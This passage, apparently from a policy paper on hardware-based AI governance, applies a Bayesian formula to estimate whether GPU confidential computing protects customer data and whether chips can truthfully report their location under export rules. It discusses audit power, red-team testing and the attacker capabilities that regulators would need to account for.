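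The assessor can then test a narrower claim, which also assumes that the customer uses a tokeniser that does not leak and accepts only current firmware. No published attack defeats this claim, so the formula applies. Suppose that, after the audits and repairs, the CPU has a 50% chance of a flaw that this attacker could find and use. Suppose also that the GPU had a 70% chance of such a flaw before anyone tested it, and that the study by Gu and colleagues, which recovered no customer data, had a power of 0.10. The study's result lowers the GPU's chance of a flaw to 68%. If the two chances are independent, the probability that the claim holds is 0.50 × 0.32, or 16%.

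The inputs are guesses, but the result shows where better evidence would help most. If an audit with a power of 0.80 also found nothing in the GPU's firmware, the GPU's figure would fall to about 30%, and the claim's probability would rise to 35%. Another audit of the TDX module would add less, because three teams have already examined it.

Even a power of 0.10 may be too high an estimate for Gu and colleagues' study of GPU-CC, because they did not test it with Intel processors, newer drivers or several GPUs together.

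The chip protects much better against a weaker attacker. A merely curious administrator, who would use a published attack but not develop one, has few options against a customer who checks both attestation reports, refuses old versions and uses a safe tokeniser. A hospital worried about such a person could reasonably rely on the chip, but a company whose model is worth billions of dollars should not rely on it alone.

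### Does it report its location truthfully when its owner wants to deceive?

For an export rule, the claim could read:

*An owner with 1,000 chips, who can spend $10 million over two years and destroy 50 of the chips, cannot make the rest appear to be at an approved site when they are somewhere else.*

This attacker has everything the administrator has, as well as the chip itself. Possible attacks include extracting the key that signs the replies, altering the firmware, signing replies faster than the server's designers assumed, and exploiting a flaw in the server that checks the replies. An owner can also withhold replies, which defeats the policy without making the chip send a false one, so an assessor should examine that separately.

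Almost none of the evidence for the first claim helps here. The TDX audits concentrated on software, and a location check need not involve the CPU. Gu and colleagues did not examine physical attacks that open the GPU's package. They point out that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but this owner can accept losing 50 chips. The prototypes of location checks worked for owners who cooperated, so they had almost no chance of revealing how a dishonest owner could cheat. TEE.fail is a reason to start with a high q, although it does not refute the claim, because it extracted a key from a CPU and not from the GPU.

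Repair is also weaker than in the first example, because this owner wants to avoid updates. The regulator could revoke a stolen key if it knew about the theft. But if another device at the approved site used the key to reply to the server, the replies would look normal, and only an inspector who looked for the chip would notice the problem.

Without a relevant test, an assessor who initially put the chance that this owner could defeat the check at 90% should keep it at 90%. That estimate is a judgement about the attacker's advantages, not a finding that the H100's keys are easy to extract, so the report should call the security claim untested rather than refuted.

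A regulator can use the formula to work out how much testing it would need. Suppose it commissions red teams with physical access, spare chips and a power of 0.60 each. If one team finds no exploitable flaw, the probability that one exists falls from 90% to 78%. It falls to 59% after two independent failures and 37% after three. The teams would have to use different methods, and each would need to show that its power is about 0.60 by testing chips with planted weaknesses. Because a 37% risk would remain even after three failures, the regulator would still need inspectors who visit without warning and count the chips.
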